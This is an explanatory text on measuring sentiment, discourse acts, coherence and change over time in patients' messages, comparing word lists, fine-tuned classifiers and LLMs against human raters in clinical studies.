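A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. Builders usually start with a model that has learned to predict missing words in a large body of text. This training teaches the model to represent each word according to its neighbours, so "negative" after "my scan came back" gets a different representation from "negative" in "a negative attitude". A word list gives "negative" the same weight in both.

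The builder then fine-tunes the model. For each message it produces one raw score per label, and a formula called softmax converts these into probabilities:

probability of a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

Suppose the raw scores for the scan message are 0.2 for positive, 1.0 for negative, 2.0 for mixed and −1.0 for neutral. The probabilities are then 0.10, 0.23, 0.63 and 0.03, so the classifier labels the message "mixed". If the human label is also "mixed", the training penalty is −ln(0.63), or 0.46. If the human label is "negative", the penalty is −ln(0.23), or 1.46. Training adjusts the model in small steps to reduce the total penalty over all examples. The builder then tests the model on messages not used in training.

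The choice of labels can matter as much as the training. If the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, none is correct for the scan message. In *Examining a sentiment algorithm on session patient records*, Huisman, Kraiss and de Vos (2024) had two people rate therapists' notes about patients with eating disorders. Of the notes rated neutral, 70% contained about equal amounts of positive and negative content. A score near zero could therefore mean that a patient has written nothing emotional, or that the patient is elated about one thing and desperate about another.

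### An LLM with written instructions

An LLM needs no training examples, only a description of the task. The review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (2026) describes a study of COVID-19 survey answers in which the researchers asked ChatGPT only for the sentiment of each sentence. That prompt doesn't specify whose feelings count, what scale to use or how to treat medical terms. In their work on clinical notes, Morsy and colleagues gave more specific instructions, telling the models whose perspective to take and asking human annotators to judge the emotional effect of the wording separately from the medical facts.

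For the scan message, the instructions might include a rating scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), a direction to ignore greetings and thanks, and a note that a negative test result is usually good news. The simplest score is the rating the model writes. But an LLM normally picks each word at random according to probabilities, so the same message may get a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next.

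Many models allow the builder to read off the probabilities instead, and multiply each rating by its probability. Suppose the model gives ratings 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20:

score = (1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.25) + (4 × 0.40) + (5 × 0.20) = 3.6

This probability-weighted score needs only one run, is repeatable, and can show small differences between messages that would both get a 4. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs* (Abdou, Sahi and colleagues, 2025) used the method on therapy messages from Talkspace, with the letters A to E in place of numbers. If a provider does not release the probabilities, the builder can ask the model the same question repeatedly and average the answers. With the probabilities above, an average of 20 answers would typically be off by about 0.24 points, and an average of 100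 by about 0.11.

A model that gave a probability of 0.35 to "very negative" and 0.65 to "very positive" would also score 3.6. Those probabilities would be sensible for the scan message, which is good and bad at once, but the average makes it look mildly cheerful. So the builder should store all five probabilities, or ask for two ratings, one for the good parts of the message and one for the bad.

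Repeatable scores can still be wrong, and they can depend on details that shouldn't matter. Changing the order of the answer letters, for example, changed many of the depression ratings in Lin's study. Abdou and colleagues rated how far writers distanced themselves from their problems, and found that longer messages tended to get somewhat higher ratings (a correlation of 0.16), though their main results held after they corrected for length.

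### What medical language does to a score

The best-known scoring errors involve test results. On a word list that gives "positive" a weight of 0.75, "My biopsy came back positive" scores +0.34, about the same as "It's a good day". Similarly, "progress" is usually good news but bad news in cancer, and "growth" and "tender" are pleasant words in everyday use but can describe a tumour or pain. Developers can delete such words from the list or add entries for phrases like "came back negative", but patients will always use some wordings the list doesn't cover. Classifiers and LLMs handle these phrases better because they take the surrounding words into account, though they may still misread a bare "It was positive!!" without the earlier messages.

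Symptom words lower the score even when the patient isn't upset. Suppose "pain" has a weight of −0.75 and "gone" is not on the list. "The pain has gone" then scores −0.38, and "I have pain" scores −0.43. Patients who report symptoms carefully, as their clinic asked them to, will look unhappier than patients who never mention them. Taking symptom words off the list would prevent this, but it would also remove much of what a clinician wants to know. It is better to extract symptoms into a separate field.

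The right weight may also depend on the diagnosis. The software that Huisman and colleagues tested counted "exercising" and "compensating" as positive in notes about a patient with anorexia, where both usually describe the illness. It had no score for "taking space", which meant recovery in that clinic, and it marked the neutral term "emotion regulation" as negative. The developers had already adapted this software to mental health care, so adapting a tool to a broad field may not be enough for a particular clinic.

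Politeness can raise or lower a message's score. "Thanks so much" at the start of a message is often just a convention. So is "Sorry to bother you again", but it may score as negative because of "sorry" and "bother", even though neither word expresses distress here. Removing greetings and sign-offs before scoring handles the easy cases, but it doesn't help with patients who stay cheerful throughout a message to avoid being a nuisance.

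Sarcasm is a good reason to prefer models that use context. Scoring by word list would rate "Wonderful, a fourth referral" as positive. An LLM will often recognize the sarcasm, particularly if it also has the previous messages, which show that the first three referrals didn't help. Without those messages, a reader might reasonably think the patient was pleased.

When a relative writes, the score could describe the relative's feelings or the patient's. A single score for "Mum is comfortable but I'm not coping" mixes good news about the patient with bad news about the daughter. Huisman's raters agreed to score only feelings that came from the patient, whereas the software scored everything in the note, including the therapist's own views. An LLM can return a separate rating for each person mentioned. For portals, checking whether the message came from a relative's login also helps, though relatives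 often use the patient's.

Translation adds errors that are hard to spot from English. The sentimentr developer has not tested the package in other languages but thinks it may work for related ones if the user supplies a new word list. The manual shows how to do this for Danish, where "I like" is "jeg kan godt lide" and "lide" on its own means "suffer". The sample list gives "kan godt" a positive weight and has no entry for "lide", but a list translated word by word would probably score "I like" as negative. If patients write through a translation app, the app may also flatten the tone before the clinic receives the message. It is safer to score the original text with a tool tested in that language and to keep the original next to the translation.

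### How well scores agree with human raters

*Validating Automated Sentiment Analysis of Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Patient Texts* (Provoost, Ruwaard and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test on patients' own writing, from the Netherlands. In the study, 52 psychology students rated 493 texts from patients in online treatment for depression, with about eight ratings per text. A Dutch tool that uses a word list and grammar rules scored the same texts. The intraclass correlation, for which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.58 among the students and 0.55 between the software and the students' average.

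Provoost and colleagues concluded that the software did about as well as a randomly chosen student. This overrates the software, because an average of eight ratings is much less noisy than one person's rating and so is easier to agree with. If single students agree with each other at 0.58, one student should agree with the average of eight others at roughly 0.7. When texts were sorted into three categories, the software matched the students' average 66% of the time, and it labeled as positive 38 of the 197 texts that students rated negative. It did much worse on specific emotions, with zero agreement for both annoyance and acceptance.

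Huisman and colleagues asked a similar question about 460 notes on eight patients. The weighted kappa was 0.68 between their two raters and 0.29 between the software and each rater. Therapists wrote these notes, so the result is only indirect evidence about patient messages. The raters agreed with each other more than the Dutch students had, possibly because they rated the first notes together and wrote a protocol, while the students got only brief instructions. When human agreement is low, the first thing to try is a clearer definition of what to rate.

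The largest recent test, from Norway, is *Exploiting survey and online patient experience comments in general practice* (Norman, Storset and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned a Norwegian model, NorBERT3, on patients' survey comments about general practitioners. Their annotators followed a detailed guideline and met weekly to discuss hard cases, and their agreement (kappa) reached 0.92 to 0.96. The team compared the classifier with two older methods based on word counts and with an LLM given only written instructions. The table shows F1 scores on about 115 comments that none of the models had trained on.

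| Method | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned NorBERT3 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| NorMistral, an LLM with instructions only | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Support vector machine (word counts) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Naïve Bayes (word counts) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The scores in the neutral column are probably based on a handful of comments. The LLM's failure on mixed comments is more worrying, since the scan message is mixed. But NorMistral has 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it was given no examples to learn from. The table shows that training on about a thousand local comments works better than instructing a small LLM, but it doesn't show how a much stronger LLM would do.

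The same classifier then labelled comments from a website where patients rate their doctors. Its accuracy was 93% on 200 random comments. On a sample with 50 comments from each category, accuracy fell to 77%, and F1 for neutral comments was only 0.44. Neutral comments are rare on the website (69 of 76,521), so this weakness barely affects the 93% figure. It would matter a great deal in a portal inbox full of neutral messages such as appointment requests. A clinic should therefore test a classifier on its own mix of messages and, separately, on extra examples of the rare kinds, which may include the most distressed messages. In *Analyzing patient perspectives with large language models* (2025), a study of parents' and others' views on emergency research without prior consent, GPT-4 gave only 104 of 3,692 interview answers the lowest of five ratings.

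Larger LLMs have done better against word lists. *Identifying Patient Sentiment in Atopic Dermatitis Treatment* (2026) used GPT-4o to label Reddit comments about eczema drugs as positive, neutral or negative. GPT-4o matched the human labels 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. DistilBERT, a small model from the same family as NorBERT3, matched them 56% of the time. The VADER word list matched them 38% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing if the three labels were equally common. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current ones may well do better. But people discussing drugs on Reddit write differently from people asking their own doctor for help, so the 82% may not carry over to portal messages.

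Both the Reddit study and the Norwegian one measured what people think of their treatment. Norman and colleagues say so, and their classifier measures it well. Among 2,985 doctors on the rating website, the share of negative comments correlated at −0.89 with the doctor's star rating. Negative comments were less closely tied to patients' health. In the survey, patients who usually saw someone other than their own doctor had 14 times the odds of leaving a negative comment instead of a positive one. Poor mental health raised the odds by a factor of 1.7. Patients in poor physical health had about the same odds as patients in middling health (1.09 times, well within chance), although patients in good health did write fewer negative comments. A clinic that used this classifier to find sick patients would mostly find patients who were unhappy about not seeing their own doctor.

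### Which method to use

Word lists cost almost nothing to run, and messages never need to leave the hospital. The same version of a list gives a message the same score every time, and anyone can check the arithmetic, as in the table for the scan message. This makes word lists useful for research that other teams need to repeat. However, patients keep using new drug names and slang, so someone has to add the new words and then rescore the old messages to keep the scores comparable.

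A fine-tuned classifier takes more work to set up. Norman and colleagues needed 2,178 labelled comments across general practice and mental health care, with two to seven trained annotators in each round. Once trained, the classifier is cheap to run, works on the hospital's own computers and stays the same until someone retrains it. Norwegian data protection requirements ruled out sending comments to a commercial LLM, which was a main reason for choosing this method. Its results are the hardest of the three to interpret because it gives a label and probabilities but no reason.

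An LLM is the quickest to set up and the easiest to correct, since a builder can add a sentence about test results to the prompt in a minute. Using a provider's model means sending the provider patients' messages, which requires a legal basis and a contract. The provider may also replace the model, which can shift the scores. Running an open model locally avoids both problems. Abdou and colleagues fitted a compressed 70-billion-parameter model onto a single graphics processor and kept every therapy message on their own machines. An LLM can also write a reason for its rating, but that reason may have little to do with how it produced the rating.

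For a new system, the best starting point is probably an LLM that the clinic runs itself, followed by a fine-tuned classifier if the clinic can label a thousand or more messages. Either way, the clinic needs a few hundred labelled messages for testing. A word list is worth running on the same messages. If the LLM or classifier doesn't clearly outperform the word list, the labels or the instructions probably need work.

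## Analysing how a patient's messages are organised

"I've stopped the tablets" and "Can I stop the tablets?" could easily get the same tone score. A nurse would want to ring the patient who has already stopped, but could probably answer the question in a message. Discourse analysis distinguishes the two messages by identifying what the writer is doing, such as asking, reporting, requesting or disclosing.

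### Labelling a thread by hand

In this invented thread, Ruth, who has heart failure, writes: "Hi Dr Osei. My ankles have been swollen since Sunday. I can't afford more water tablets until payday, so would it be all right to take half doses? Thanks, Ruth." A nurse replies: "Thank you for telling us. Please take the full dose, and I'll ring the pharmacy about the cost today. How are you sleeping?" Ruth answers: "In the chair mostly, but it's fine."

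*PVminer* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a codebook for patients' messages. Each phrase gets a broad code and, for most codes, a narrower sub-code.

| Phrase | Code | Sub-code |
|---|---|---|
| "Hi Dr Osei" | Partnership, patient | Salutation |
| "My ankles have been swollen since Sunday" | Partnership, patient | Clinical care |
| "I can't afford more water tablets until payday" | Social determinants of health | Economic stability |
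| "would it be all right to take half doses?" | Shared decision-making, patient | Seeking approval |
| "Thanks, Ruth" | Partnership, patient | Sign-off |
| "Thank you for telling us" | Partnership, provider | Appreciation |
| "Please take the full dose" | Partnership, provider | Clinical care |
| "I'll ring the pharmacy about the cost today" | Care coordination, provider | None |
| "How are you sleeping?" | No good match | |
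| "In the chair mostly" | Partnership, patient | Clinical care |
| "it's fine" | Partnership, patient | Express opinions |

From the labels, the clinic can see that Ruth has a symptom and a money problem and is asking for permission. A tone score would show only that her first message was somewhat negative and her second, which includes the word "fine", was more cheerful, although the second contains the worse news.

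The table also leaves things out. The word "so" connects the request to the money, which means an answer about doses alone wouldn't solve Ruth's problem. Her last message doesn't mention the dose, so it's unclear whether she will follow the nurse's instruction. "In the chair mostly" makes sense only as an answer to the nurse's question, and the nurse had to ask to get that information. Software has to read the whole thread to find any of this.

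### How well software assigns the labels

Researchers have long coded conversations between doctors and patients by hand, often with the Roter Interaction Analysis System. In *EPPCMINERBEN*, Fodeh, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted this system to portal messages and built a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled examples for comparing models. They split 752 messages from Yale New Haven Health, 449 of them written by patients, into 1,933 sentences. The nine codes include giving information, patient partnership and shared decision-making. After the team practised together on 100 messages, two members labelled the threads independently and agreed with an average kappa of 0.74.

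The researchers gave 13 open LLMs written instructions and up to two worked examples. The best F1 was 0.67 for the codes and 0.48 for the sub-codes. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better. The best F1 for quoting the phrase behind a label was 0.83, but a quotation counted as correct if it contained the right phrase, so a model could pass by copying the whole sentence.

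Llama 3.3 and QwQ had similar F1 scores, about 0.64 and 0.63, but made different kinds of mistakes. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model given no examples, found 72% of the codes, and 58% of the codes it assigned were right. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, found only about 54%, but about 75% of its codes were right. A clinic that wants to catch every request for help would prefer Llama, while a researcher counting how often patients ask about costs might prefer QwQ. Worked examples didn't always help. The F1 score of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.65 to 0.53 when it was given two.

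PVminer uses a trained classifier instead. Its 1,137 labelled messages come from Yale, two charitable clinics in Texas and patient surveys. The labelling scheme has eight codes and 26 sub-codes. The team started with BERT, a small language model, and trained it further on 6.8 million unlabelled pieces of text from Yale messages. They then fine-tuned it on the labelled messages, adding a tag for who wrote each one and three keywords for its likely topic. The F1 was 0.82 for codes and 0.80 for sub-codes.

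Most of that performance didn't depend on the 6.8 million pieces of text, since ordinary BERT reached 0.81 and 0.78 in the same set-up. Versions trained on biomedical text did slightly worse, probably because patients' writing is unlike that of journal articles.

In *PVminerLLM*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLMs on the same labelled messages. With two examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had an F1 of 0.51 on sub-codes, and fine-tuning raised this to 0.81. A model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 0.17 to 0.72. As with the Norwegian survey comments, about a thousand local labels improved accuracy more than using a larger model did. The fine-tuned Llama was barely more accurate than the far smaller BERT, but it also quotes the phrase behind each label, which a nurse would need to check its work.

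The overall scores hide large differences between labels. The table gives F1 for some of the sub-codes.

| Sub-code | Llama 70B, two examples | PVminer (BERT) | PVminerLLM (fine-tuned Llama 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salutation | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sign-off | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Clinical care | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Economic stability | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Seeking approval | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
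| Health care access and quality | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Stating preferences | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Neighbourhood and built environment | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Making a decision | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Checking understanding | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Acknowledging the patient's expertise | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Greetings and sign-offs are easy to label and very common, so they raise the overall F1, which gives every occurrence of a label the same weight. Money problems are also fairly easy, since patients tend to say outright that they can't afford something. The models do worse on rare labels, and had almost no examples of the rarest ones to learn from. They also do worse on labels that people express indirectly. A patient may write about three missed appointments without mentioning that the bus no longer runs, and a doctor and patient can settle on a treatment over several messages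 without anyone writing "decide".

Even a label that PVminer recognises well may not be much use to a clinic. "Clinical care" covers symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and procedures, so Ruth's swollen ankles and a routine question about a blood test both get that label. PVminer also reads each message separately, so it would classify "In the chair mostly" without the question about sleep. Fodeh and colleagues name this as a limitation.

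A clinic that wants to use such labels for triage should probably write its own short list of labels that would change what staff do. Recognising "reports a new symptom", "has run out of a medicine" and "has changed a dose without asking" would be more useful than recognising greetings perfectly.

### Coherence and psychosis

In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality, for example through delusions or hallucinations. Some people's speech also becomes disorganised, and listeners struggle to see how one idea leads to the next. Psychiatrists call this formal thought disorder. Measuring it would give direct information about the patient's illness, which labelling messages as requests or complaints does not.

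The usual method turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Software multiplies the vectors of two neighbouring sentences number by number and adds up the products. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and around 0 for unrelated ones. The coherence score is the average result over all neighbouring pairs.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example:

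| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| The rash on my arm is spreading. | (0.96, 0, 0.28) |
| I start a new job on Monday. | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |
| The cream isn't helping. | (0.80, 0, 0.60) |

similarity of sentences 1 and 2 = (0.96 × 0) + (0 × 0.96) + (0.28 × 0.28) = 0.08

similarity of sentences 2 and 3 = (0 × 0.80) + (0.96 × 0) + (0.28 × 0.60) = 0.17

coherence = (0.08 + 0.17) ÷ 2 = 0.12

Moving the sentence about the job to the end would raise the score to 0.55, because the two sentences about the rash would then be next to each other. Either version would be clear to a nurse.

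According to *Natural Language Processing markers in first episode psychosis*, Elvevåg and colleagues were the first to measure coherence in patients' speech with word vectors. Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015) made the idea famous with *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*. They analysed interviews with young people at high risk and tried to predict who would later develop psychosis from the coherence and grammatical complexity of their speech. Cecchi and Corcoran (2018), in *Automated Analysis of Recent-Onset and Prodromal Schizophrenia*, gave that study's accuracy as 100%.

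A classifier with perfect accuracy in its first study rarely does as well on new patients. *Language Disturbance as a Predictor of Psychosis Onset in Youth* (Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues, 2018) later applied the approach to another group's interviews. The review *Language abnormalities in schizophrenia* reports 79% accuracy on test data for a classifier that relied on lower and more variable coherence and less use of possessive pronouns. The editorial *Natural language processing and artificial intelligence tools* describes another classifier, which sorted interviews into no risk, at risk and first psychotic episode with 82% accuracy. One of its most useful features was filled pauses, such as "um", which patients hardly ever type.

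All these classifiers assume that similarity between neighbouring words or sentences is a fair measure of coherence. He, Grodzki and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* and found little support for it. They point out that the scrambled "fox tree jumped over the a" scores higher for similarity between neighbouring words (0.194) than "A fox jumped over the tree" (0.160). They then compared 131 automatic measures with human ratings of coherence for 4,800 English, 1,002 Danish and 500 Chinese texts. Only six held up across all three languages, and almost all of the correlations were below 0.3. Average similarity between neighbouring words was not among the six, but average similarity between neighbouring sentences was, so there is weak support for the method in the example.

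Less coherent speech is a real symptom of psychosis. He and colleagues also had people rate how coherently 94 volunteers described pictures. Ratings were clearly lower for people in a first episode of psychosis than for healthy volunteers, and somewhat lower for people with chronic schizophrenia. Early detection would be most valuable for people at high risk. The difference for the 18 people in that group was small enough to be chance, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

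### Do short typed messages contain enough text?

Most of this research used speech. The largest test on typed text, *Reduced speech coherence in psychosis-related social media forum posts* (Plank and Zlomuzica, 2024), analysed 1.3 million Reddit posts. After adjusting for length and emotional tone, average coherence was 0.251 in a schizophrenia forum and 0.272 in a depression forum. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random post from the schizophrenia forum would score lower than one from the depression forum about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

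Much of the variation had nothing to do with psychosis. Sentence length explained about seven times as much of the variation as the forum did. Posts in an autism forum scored almost the same as those in the schizophrenia forum, and the lowest scores came from a forum on dissociative identity disorder. Posting in a forum also doesn't mean that someone has the diagnosis.

Portal messages are much shorter than these posts. Posts in the schizophrenia forum averaged 156 words and about nine sentences, giving eight pairs to compare. Messages in the EPPCMinerBen data averaged 37 words and 2.6 sentences, giving between one and two pairs, and many of those sentences are greetings or sign-offs. A clinic would need about five messages to get as many pairs as in one Reddit post. That would take two years at the 2025 average of 2.5 messages per patient, and the resulting score barely distinguishes two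 forums.

Missing punctuation makes coherence even harder to score. One real message in the PVminerLLM paper asks for a heart-rhythm drug in a single run of more than 30 words, and mentions only at the end that the patient has none left. The only full stop after that comes before the patient's name, so software would measure how similar the request is to the signature. Coherence scores may be worth studying in text-based therapy, where a client can write more than 100 messages in a few weeks, but portal messages don't contain enough text for them.

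### Predicting emergency interventions on a crisis line

Crisis conversations are longer, and a counsellor is asking questions. In the second study of their paper, Low and colleagues tried to predict which conversations on Crisis Text Line would end with a request for emergency services. Counsellors ask about suicidal thoughts, then a plan, then access to means, then whether the person might act within 48 hours. If the risk seems high, they involve a supervisor, who may contact the emergency services when the person can't agree on a safety plan.

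The researchers scored each conversation on 49 known risk factors for suicide by measuring its similarity to many typical phrases that they had tested in their first study. They added a few measures of the exchange, such as how much the texter wrote compared with the counsellor, and trained a model that combines many decision trees. The training set had 3,500 conversations, half of which had ended in an intervention, and the test set had 2,358, of which 206 (9%) had.

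They summarised accuracy with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value over all possible cut-offs. This area was about 0.52 after the first 28 messages and 0.62 for whole conversations, with most of the improvement coming by the 64th message. Random flagging would score the same as the base rate, for which the paper gives two values. Its chart uses 0.22, which makes 0.62 nearly three times as good as chance, but the test set's rate of 0.09 would make it about seven times as good.

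| Predictor | Importance |
|---|---|
| Lethal means for suicide | 5,107 |
| Other substance use and overdose | 2,965 |
| Texter's word count compared with the counsellor's | 1,951 |
| Police and incarceration | 831 |
| Number of counsellor messages | 689 |
| Depressed mood | 624 |
| Anxiety | 487 |
| Active suicidal thoughts and planning | 235 |
| Hopelessness | 180 |

Importance measures how much a predictor improved the model's splits, and only the relative sizes are meaningful. The third row is the most interesting for discourse analysis because who wrote more mattered more to the model than any mention of mood. Conversations in which the texter wrote more than the counsellor were more likely to end in an intervention. People in acute danger may have more to say, or counsellors may switch to short, direct questions once they are worried. If the second explanation is right, the model is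 partly detecting the counsellor's concern.

This problem affects the whole study, because counsellors and supervisors decide when to intervene. Their protocol has them ask about means, so it isn't surprising that mentions of means predict their decisions. The comparison group strengthens the effect because it contained only people who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or timeframe. This made means a very good way to tell the groups apart and suicidal thoughts a poor one. The study also left out everyone in between, such as people with a plan whom the counsellor managed to calm down. These are the hardest cases, and a working system would encounter them every day.

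The model could still help a supervisor notice a conversation sooner. To find out whether it detects danger that counsellors miss, researchers would need outcomes from outside the conversation, such as hospital records. Those outcomes would have to include people who never got an intervention.

### Reading what the writer avoids

Some of the most important information in a message is what the writer seems to be avoiding. A patient who writes "It's only a lump, my sister had dozens" may be reasoning sensibly from family history or avoiding the thought of cancer. Psychologists use the term "defence mechanisms" for the automatic strategies people use to manage distress. *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* (2026) describes a competition to detect them in text.

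The data came from 200 English conversations in which one person sought emotional support from another. Two trained annotators gave each of the 2,336 messages from help-seekers one of nine labels. Seven are levels on an established clinical scale, from "action" defences such as passive aggression up to "high-adaptive" ones such as humour and self-observation. The other two are "no defences" and "needs more information". The annotators' kappa was 0.64, which may overstate how well they would have agreed on their own, because an LLM tool suggested ranked labels as they worked and could have led both to the same label.

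The best of the 21 teams in the final ranking had an accuracy of 70%, but 52% of the messages were "high-adaptive". The organisers therefore ranked teams by macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each label and so gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. They left "no defences" out of the average. The winning score was 0.42. A fine-tuned baseline from the organisers scored 0.31, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only instructions, scored 0.26. The winner combined nine models that differed in their training and in the labels they covered.

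All four top systems chose "high-adaptive" too often. In a clinic, that mistake would make people who are minimising their problems look as if they were coping well. The cheerful message about sleeping in a "quite cosy" chair could easily be misread this way. It could be humour, denial or a plain description of a comfortable chair, and a human reader couldn't tell which without knowing the patient.

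The scheme has a label for that situation, "needs more information", but the annotators used it for only 35 messages, and a fair number of the systems never predicted it correctly. A clinic would need the label far more often, because a portal message usually comes with much less context than a long supportive conversation. The organisers intend the data only for research and warn against using the models to diagnose anyone.

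## Following a patient's language over time

Someone who knows how a patient usually writes will notice when a chatty person turns brief or a gloomy one brightens. Software can learn some of this from the patient's older messages. It then has to judge whether a new message is more or less cheerful than is typical for that patient, which is usually closer to what a clinician wants to know than how the patient compares with everybody else.

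### Building a trajectory

The software groups a patient's messages into periods, averages the scores within each period, and compares each average with the patient's average over the whole record. Longer periods hold more messages and give steadier averages, but a patient can deteriorate badly before a long period ends. Researchers often divide the periods at the dates when the patient completes questionnaires, so that each questionnaire has a matching set of messages.

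Suppose two patients in text-based therapy, Ana and Ben, fill in the PHQ-9 every three weeks, and software rates the tone of each message from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Ana's four messages in the first three weeks score 4.4, 3.8, 4.2 and 3.6, an average of 4.0.

| Patient and period | Average tone | Compared with own average | PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, weeks 1–3 | 4.0 | +0.3 | 4 |
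| Ana, weeks 4–6 | 3.7 | 0 | 7 |
| Ana, weeks 7–9 | 3.4 | −0.3 | 10 |
| Ben, weeks 1–3 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 16 |
| Ben, weeks 4–6 | 2.5 | 0 | 13 |
| Ben, weeks 7–9 | 2.8 | +0.3 | 10 |

In the last three weeks, Ana and Ben both have a PHQ-9 score of 10. Ben is recovering and Ana is getting worse, but Ben sounds gloomier in those weeks, so anyone who compared only their tone would worry about him.

The between-person effect describes how the two patients differ on average. Ana's tone is 1.2 points higher than Ben's and her PHQ-9 score is 6 points lower, so each extra point of tone goes with 5 fewer points on the questionnaire. The within-person effect describes what happens when one patient changes. Whenever Ana or Ben sounds 0.3 points brighter than usual, the PHQ-9 score is 3 points below that patient's average, which makes 10 points per point of tone. A regression can estimate both effects at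 once:

PHQ-9 = overall average + b × (patient's average tone − everyone's average tone) + w × (this period's tone − patient's average tone)

Here the overall PHQ-9 average is 10, the average tone across everyone is 3.1, b is −5 and w is −10. For Ana's last period, the formula gives 10 − (5 × 0.6) + (10 × 0.3) = 10, which matches the table.

Among real patients, b can be large even when w is close to zero. People with long-standing depression may write gloomily out of habit and continue to do so as they recover. Their tone would distinguish them from other patients but wouldn't reflect their improvement. A clinic needs to know w to monitor treatment, but a study that reports only one overall correlation doesn't show whether w differs from zero.

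The table also uses information that a live system wouldn't have. Ana's own average includes weeks 7 to 9, but software running in week 3 would have no baseline, and in week 9 it could only compare her 3.4 with the 3.85 of the earlier periods.

Having few messages makes this even harder. Ana's first four scores typically differ from their average by 0.37, so the average is uncertain by about 0.37 ÷ √4, or 0.18. If the next period is equally variable, the difference between the two averages is uncertain by about 0.26, and her first drop of 0.3 could easily be chance. With 40 messages in each period, the uncertainty would shrink to about 0.08. A patient who writes two or three portal messages a year has no usable trajectory, which is a serious obstacle to detecting depression early from these messages.

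### Linguistic distance in 3,727 Talkspace clients

Abdou and colleagues ran this kind of analysis on a random sample of 3,727 people who used Talkspace between 2016 and 2019. Every three weeks, Talkspace asked users to complete the PHQ-8 and the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. The two totals were correlated at 0.76, so the researchers added them into one symptom score.

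The study measured linguistic distance, or how far a writer steps back from their own situation. Laboratory research has linked more distant language to better control of emotions. The older way to measure distance uses software that counts words. It averages the share of verbs that are not in the present tense and the share of pronouns that do not refer to the writer alone. In "I felt awful but she helped me", both verbs are in the past, and one of the three pronouns refers to someone else, so the distance is (1 + 0.33) ÷ 2, or 0.67.

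As an alternative, the researchers gave an LLM, Llama 3.1 70B, a definition of psychological distance and had it assign each message a probability-weighted score. They then averaged the scores over the period between questionnaires and separated within-person from between-person differences. In the table, a standardised effect (beta) of −0.21 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in distance goes with symptoms 0.21 standard deviations lower.

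| What the researchers compared | Standardised effect | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and time in treatment | +0.09 | 0.4% |
| Symptoms, and a client's distance relative to that client's own average | −0.06 | 1.5% |
| Symptoms, and a client's average distance relative to other clients | −0.21 | 3.0% |

All three are very unlikely to be due to chance. The LLM's effects were larger than those from word counts in every row, but in the within-person comparison, the one that matters for monitoring, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. An 8-billion-parameter version of the same model gave inconsistent results.

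Effects of this size can be useful in research on groups. Individual quirks average out across thousands of clients, so a therapy company could study whether clients in one programme start to step back from their problems sooner than clients in another.

Linguistic distance is almost useless for judging one person's condition. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, then of any two periods from the same client, the one with more distant language would have fewer symptoms about 52 to 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For two different clients, the figure would be about 56%. If a client's symptom score typically lies 5 points from the client's own average, a prediction that ignored the messages would be off by 5 points, and one that used linguistic distance would be off by 4.96. This evidence is too weak for a therapist to tell a client that their writing shows they are improving.

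### When word counts and the LLM disagree

The two measures correlated at only 0.51, so Abdou and colleagues read the messages on which the measures differed most and published paraphrases to protect the clients. One client described a job as a way to afford things and not part of their identity. The message was in the present tense and about the writer, so the word count gave the lowest possible score, while the LLM gave a high one. Another client raved about a concert in the past tense without using "I". The word count gave the highest possible score and the LLM a low one. In both cases, the LLM's score seems to fit the concept being measured better.

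However, a client who felt detached, as if watching their own life from outside, also got a high distance score from the LLM. High scores go with fewer symptoms across the sample, yet a clinician might well record that feeling as a symptom. The happy concertgoer got a low score, which goes with more symptoms. An LLM can be right about how distant a message is and still give a misleading impression of the client. The researchers had no human ratings to compare with the LLM's.

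The strongest within-person result came from the therapists' messages. The LLM rated 273,208 of them for how much each encouraged the client to step back. In periods when a therapist did this more than usual, the client had fewer symptoms (an effect of −0.16, explaining 8.9% of the variance). The therapists' own use of distanced language made no detectable difference.

But encouragement also rose steadily during treatment while symptoms fell, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. In analyses that took time into account, the therapists' encouragement statistically accounted for about 5.6% of the link between time in treatment and symptoms, and the clients' own distancing for 0.8%. Therapists may also find it easier to encourage a new perspective in someone who already feels better.

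### Detecting switches and escalations

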